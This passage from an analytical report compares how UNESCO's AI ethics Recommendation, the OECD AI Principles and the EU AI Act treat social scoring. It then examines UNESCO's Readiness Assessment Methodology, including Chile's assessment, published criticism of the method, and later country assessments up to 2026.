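| Human rights | Take precedence over custom; new AI laws must comply with them | AI actors should respect them, including privacy, equality and labour rights | Bans on some uses and duties for high-risk systems protect fundamental rights |
| Environment | A chapter of its own; no use of AI if the damage is disproportionate | A general aim | Energy records for general-purpose models; mostly voluntary for high-risk systems |
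| Monitoring | States evaluate themselves and report to UNESCO | An OECD committee reports to member governments | National authorities and the European Commission |

The Recommendation and the OECD Principles have the same legal force, so the choice between them depends on membership and content. The OECD text is much shorter, with five principles and five recommendations for governments. The AI Act, by contrast, is an EU regulation. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that such a regulation binds companies as well as governments, and that individuals can rely on it in ordinary national courts.

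The EU AI Act, however, concentrates its duties on high-risk systems, and for most others it has only limited transparency rules or voluntary codes. Much of what the UNESCO Recommendation says about culture, education and development has no counterpart in the Act.

### Social scoring under each text

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse as a result. For example, a city might use AI to rate residents on unpaid bills, traffic offences and social media posts, and move people with low scores down the waiting list for housing.

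Under paragraph 26 of the Recommendation, "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This is advice, because the text is voluntary and uses "should not", although UNESCO's publicity called it a ban. If a city introduced a scheme that residents considered social scoring, they could quote the sentence to the city council or a newspaper, but they could not take a complaint to UNESCO under it. The city could also deny that its scheme was social scoring, because the drafters did not define the term.

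The OECD Principles do not mention social scoring, so the residents would have to argue from the general principle that AI actors should respect privacy, equality and other human rights.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits scoring that leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Losing a place in a housing queue over a traffic offence fits the first description well. A company that sold the city such a system would risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies, so the city might escape a fine, but it would still have to stop. The 2021 draft banned only scoring by public authorities or on their behalf, but the final ban also covers private companies.

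China backed the Recommendation and still runs its social credit system, a collection of government programmes that record whether people and companies obey the law and pay their debts. Researchers disagree about how far the system scores individuals and how much of it depends on AI. In the final report, UNESCO's rapporteur recorded no Chinese objection to the sentence on social scoring, but China had little reason to object because the term was not defined.

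### China, the United States and the limits of membership

China's support nevertheless gives the Recommendation an advantage over the OECD Principles. China is not an OECD member, although in 2019 it endorsed the G20's AI principles, which were based on the OECD's. With the Recommendation, other governments have a longer and more specific text to quote to China on matters from surveillance to court proceedings.

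The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, did not take part in adopting the Recommendation. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and followed the 2021 negotiations as an observer. Golpayegani and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the Recommendation as the only international AI document agreed by all recognised countries. The United States rejoined in July 2023, and so became one of the states that the General Conference asks to apply the Recommendation. In July 2025 the US government announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026.

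The US departure from UNESCO will make little difference to American companies' legal duties, since the Recommendation never created any. An American company that sells an AI system in the EU has to comply with the AI Act whether or not the US belongs to UNESCO.

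## The readiness assessment and what it can show

In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, UNESCO promised a tool to help interested states assess how ready they are to apply the text. That tool is the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), or RAM, a questionnaire that UNESCO staff wrote with guidance from more than 20 experts. UNESCO launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022, together with the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), a tool for examining a single AI system.

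In June 2021, Russia objected to both the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment (EIA) on the grounds that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. It also wanted the EIA's name in lower case. The chair would not accept new amendments at that stage, so UNESCO's rapporteur recorded the objection. The head of UNESCO's social and human sciences sector replied that practical tools were part of UNESCO's mandate, and that it had often helped interested states apply earlier agreements. This is a good argument that UNESCO may offer a questionnaire.

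### How a country gets its report

UNESCO selects countries by consulting its field offices and headquarters, responding to requests from governments, or both. A state that expects an embarrassing result can stay out. Once a country has agreed, UNESCO looks for high-level political support so that ministries will cooperate with the people collecting information. It also sets up a national team, which ideally includes a UNESCO specialist, officials from the ministry in charge of AI and other ministries, academics, and representatives of civil society and business.

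UNESCO's guidance is inconsistent about who leads the assessment. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts it with the team's support. In the annex, which UNESCO wrote for its field offices, the team leads, and a consultant "could be hired" to coordinate the assessment and compile the members' contributions. If money is short, one consultant may cover several countries. A consultant who only compiles contributions has less freedom to contradict a ministry than one who runs the assessment.

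The team receives training at a launch event and may meet again halfway through to discuss missing data. Towards the end, it presents a draft to a wider group for comment. UNESCO then publishes a country report with a roadmap of the institutions the country should build or strengthen. A government can ask UNESCO to repeat the assessment later and track the country's progress.

### The five dimensions

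The RAM begins with five general questions and then covers five dimensions. Each dimension has quantitative questions and qualitative ones, which are mostly about laws and policies.

| Dimension | A qualitative question | A quantitative one |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Is there a law or policy on remedies for harm caused by AI? | Score on the Open Data Inventory |
| Social and cultural | Is there a policy on AI's environmental impact? | Gender gap in internet use |
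| Scientific and educational | Are there AI ethics courses for the general public? | AI ethics publications per person |
| Economic | Is there a strategy for AI's effects on jobs? | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills |
| Technical and infrastructural | Does the country help to set AI standards? | Distance to the nearest data centre |

UNESCO can fill in many of the figures beforehand from public databases, such as those of the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, and the country can update them. In a few places the RAM is more specific than the Recommendation. For example, it includes a sub-question on whether a country's environmental policy covers AI's water use, which paragraph 84 of the Recommendation does not mention.

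The RAM has no overall score. UNESCO wrote that its aim is "not to rank countries against each other", although it allowed comparisons on particular topics. This suits a tool for countries at very different stages and probably makes governments more willing to take part, but a weak result attracts less attention than a low ranking would.

### Chile's AI strategy in ten sub-questions

Chile was the first country to complete the process. The consultancy Foresight drafted UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023), working with the science ministry and with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. More than 300 people took part in the consultations.

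Question 2.2.1.1 is whether the country has a national AI strategy. Chile has had one since 2021, its National AI Policy. Ten sub-questions follow:

| Sub-question | Chile's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Has anyone assessed whether the strategy works? | No; Chile lacks ways to track this |
| 2. Does it have an ethical component? | Yes, as part of one of three main themes |
| 3. Did a diverse team create it? | People from many professions; no figures on women or minorities |
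| 4. Did the team consult others? | Yes, with 6,000 participants in the first stage and 209 people and organisations in the second |
| 5. Does it refer to human rights? | Yes, as one of four principles |
| 6. Is there a detailed implementation plan? | Yes, with 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives |
| 7. Does a dedicated body lead the work? | The science ministry leads, with a committee of ministries |
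| 8. Is there a budget? | Yes, about US$32 million |
| 9. Does it require impact assessments before some uses of AI? | No answer in the section on AI policy |
| 10. Does it provide for monitoring and evaluation? | Not adequately; the consultants recommended adding a section on this |

Chile did well on the contents of the policy and how the government had prepared it. Its clearest gap was evaluation, because nobody knew whether the 185 initiatives were working. Only the first sub-question is about results, and a team could answer it with a yes or no, although UNESCO also asks for details and a link to any evaluation.

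The third answer addresses a slightly different question from the one UNESCO asked, which was about men, women and minorities. The consultants listed engineers, lawyers, sociologists, economists and psychologists, and added that the working groups had aimed for inclusive representation, "although not explicitly stated".

### From the answers to the roadmap

The report ends with 20 recommendations, each with a responsible institution, a timeframe and a priority. Anyone can therefore check whether the science ministry did what the consultants asked it to do by the end of 2024. The Recommendation itself does not make this kind of check possible.

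The consultants gave high priority to updating the National AI Policy and said the update should include the new section on monitoring. They also proposed, as a medium priority, a formal body with an explicit mandate to carry out the policy. They suggested that a future AI law could require impact assessments before AI is used in critical areas such as health care and justice.

However, the consultants gave low priority to creating early ways to assess the policy, with a report on compliance in 2025. This makes some sense, since a government has to write a policy before anyone can evaluate it, but it meant that the gap in the first answer led to one of the least urgent items on the list. The consultants said they chose their top recommendations for their effect on several RAM indicators. This method favours measures that improve many answers at once, which may not be the ones that matter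 most to people.

One high-priority item for Chile fits poorly with the Recommendation's chapter on the environment. Chile had no specific policy on AI's environmental impact, and the consultants proposed a working group to study it. In the same item, they recommended simpler permits for data centres, arguing that Chile's clean energy could reduce the global AI industry's carbon footprint. Under paragraph 84, states should first assess AI's environmental effects, including those of the hardware.

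In May 2024 Chile's government presented an updated policy, an action plan and an AI bill. UNESCO (2024) announced that these followed its recommendations. The assessment probably influenced the details, but the government was already updating the policy when the consultants wrote their report. Foresight Consulting (2024) called the RAM "a complementary exercise" in that effort.

### Published criticism

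People outside UNESCO had little chance to judge the RAM before the end of 2023. GPD and Kaushik wrote in 2021, before the RAM existed, and the first country report only came out in 2023. Later criticism is more useful, though some of it comes from people who worked on the assessments.

Foresight Consulting's seven lessons from Chile are candid for a firm describing its own project. Governments may resist an assessment if they expect to do badly, and Chile cooperated because its science ministry wanted a new policy anyway. People who attend consultations have usually chosen to come and may not represent society as a whole. Foresight found that policymakers are "eager to share how they use AI (even if they are not!)". Busy officials shared little when the consultants approached them one at a time, but talked freely in a group when nobody called it an evaluation. Such group discussions are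 a sensible way to collect information, but a team that relies on them needs to check whether the systems officials describe are in use.

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, criticised AI readiness indexes in general for rewarding formal strategies and patents. Levy Yeyati argued that they overlook informal economies and countries that use AI before writing a strategy, and so put Latin America and the Caribbean at a particular disadvantage. The criticism applies only partly to the RAM, which includes strategies and patents but does not add them up into a score.

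### Weaknesses in the questionnaire itself

Comparing the questions with the Recommendation reveals other problems. The RAM records laws, skills and equipment much more readily than effects on people. It covers some facts about people's lives, such as internet use and trust in technology, but has no question about how many people have complained about an AI system, lost a benefit because of one, or won compensation.

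The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud in the years up to 2019, and for part of that time it used a risk-scoring algorithm in which nationality was a factor. The Netherlands already had a data protection law, a data protection authority and a freedom of information act, all of which a readiness assessment carried out then would have recorded as strengths.

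The questionnaire also leaves out some of the Recommendation's firmest provisions. It has no questions on social scoring, mass surveillance, or whether a human makes the final decision in matters of life and death. A government that scores its citizens could complete every section without mentioning it. UNESCO encourages teams to add useful details beyond what it asks for, but a ministry is unlikely to volunteer that its government uses social scoring.

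Teams also do not have to answer every question. UNESCO accepts that the questionnaire may be too long for that, and asks only for enough information to cover each category. This is reasonable for a country with few statisticians, but it also makes awkward questions easy to skip. A reader cannot tell whether a missing answer means "no", "unknown" or "nobody asked".

Figures borrowed from other sources can become misleading when repeated. When it launched Chile's report, UNESCO wrote that 38% of men studying science or mathematics hoped to work in science or technology at the age of 30, compared with 23% of women. The matching RAM indicator uses the OECD's 2018 PISA survey, which tests 15-year-olds, so the figures are probably about schoolchildren five years before the launch. For cybersecurity, the RAM links to a ranking by Comparitech, a website that reviews security products. Chile's consultants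 instead used the International Telecommunication Union's index, which was a better choice but makes comparison with other countries harder.

The government's place on the team is a smaller problem than it might seem. Officials know which systems and budgets exist, and the assessors could not find out much without them. In Chile, the consultants still listed eight shortcomings in the data protection law, including weak enforcement and too few limits on public bodies. But Chile's ministry wanted reform. If a ministry does not, the RAM's only safeguard is the other members of the team.

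### The Ethical Impact Assessment and GPD's fear

In August 2021, Global Partners Digital thought the Ethical Impact Assessment could become a standard assessment for states and companies, one that took proper account of human rights. It also feared that the new assessment might distract from those based purely on human rights.

The design of the RAM gives this fear some support. Sub-question 9 covers "AI impact assessment" of any kind, so a country can answer yes without examining human rights. UNESCO's staff also present the EIA at the final workshop of each RAM, where the national team discusses adopting it. A government with no impact assessment of its own would naturally start with the EIA.

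The fear that governments would use UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) in place of a human rights assessment has not come true in Europe. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights. The risk is greater in countries without such a law. The European Commission is funding a project to pilot the EIA and UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology in 18 countries, which should show whether governments use the EIA alongside a human rights assessment or instead of one.

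### Assessments up to 2026

When Chile's report came out, UNESCO was working with more than 50 countries. UNESCO (2025) counted over 70 countries carrying out the RAM, including those that had only started. Kazakhstan began in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

The Netherlands was the first European country to finish the assessment. Two ministries commissioned the research organisation TNO, which collected data on about 100 indicators and held two workshops with experts. TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025) praised the country's robust laws and its public register of government algorithms, and recommended continued attention to AI governance. The headline presents the RAM as a graded test, which UNESCO did not intend. The good marks came partly from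 other organisations' rankings, such as the UN's e-government indexes. TNO stressed its independence but also saw "great opportunities" to follow up the recommendations through research, and named two of its own projects.

Cambodia, a much poorer country, had more basic gaps. The OECD's online summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) mentions work on data protection, cybersecurity and AI ethics guidelines, but also the lack of a finished national AI strategy and some fragmentation between institutions. These findings give Cambodia a usable list of things to do. The Dutch government probably learned less from its assessment, since it already knew about its register and the EU's laws.

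Brazil's government, which held the G20 presidency in 2024, adapted the RAM for a wider survey with UNESCO's help, and 17 members and seven guest countries replied. The G20's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024) describes the result as an initial assessment and states that it does not aim to rank or benchmark countries. Much of the information came directly from governments.

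At least one finding in the toolkit needs more caution. The toolkit states that 15 of the 17 members had ethical guidelines on AI and recognised the need to bring some policies into line with UNESCO's Recommendation. The part about policies is almost word for word what UNESCO's 2023 report said about Chile, which is neither a G20 member nor one of the seven guests. UNESCO's staff co-wrote the toolkit and may have reused the wording. This makes the statement weak evidence that 15 governments wanted to follow the Recommendation more closely.

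UNESCO's 2025 account of the obstacles, written for a UN commission on science and technology, is more concrete:

- In Senegal, women made up fewer than 30% of students in science and technology, and farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in the countryside.
- In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, compared with about 44% worldwide.
- Indonesia spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development.
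- In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns and cities.

The Senegalese farming tools are the closest item on this list to an effect of AI on people. The other figures are about skills, money and connections, and a government could have found most of them without the RAM. UNESCO also overstated its evidence on Chile when it said that poor data coordination caused officials' limited knowledge of technology and the lack of ethical analysis. Chile's report lists these as separate obstacles.

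### UNESCO's capacity for the work

Most assessments depend on donors. According to UNESCO's 2025 account, the McGovern Foundation has paid for work in 15 countries, Japan for 24 and the European Commission for 18. If no country is counted twice, these three donors have supported 57 of about 70 assessments. Repeat assessments, which would show whether a country has improved, also need funding, and donors could stop providing it.

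UNESCO's field offices, which run the assessments locally, are also under strain. In *Review of management and administration*, written for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, Goitsemang (2026) reported that UNESCO had high vacancy rates, particularly in the field, and uneven coordination between headquarters and field offices, and that voluntary contributions had become central to keeping the organization running. These findings are about UNESCO as a whole and do not show that any country report is poor, but they make it doubtful that UNESCO can give 70 governments much help with their roadmaps after the reports come out.

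Governments can also use the AI Landscape Assessments run by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of these, completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. A small ministry that takes part in both UNESCO's and UNDP's assessments may have to answer many of the same questions twice, which is the sort of duplication UNESCO's Executive Board had wanted to avoid.
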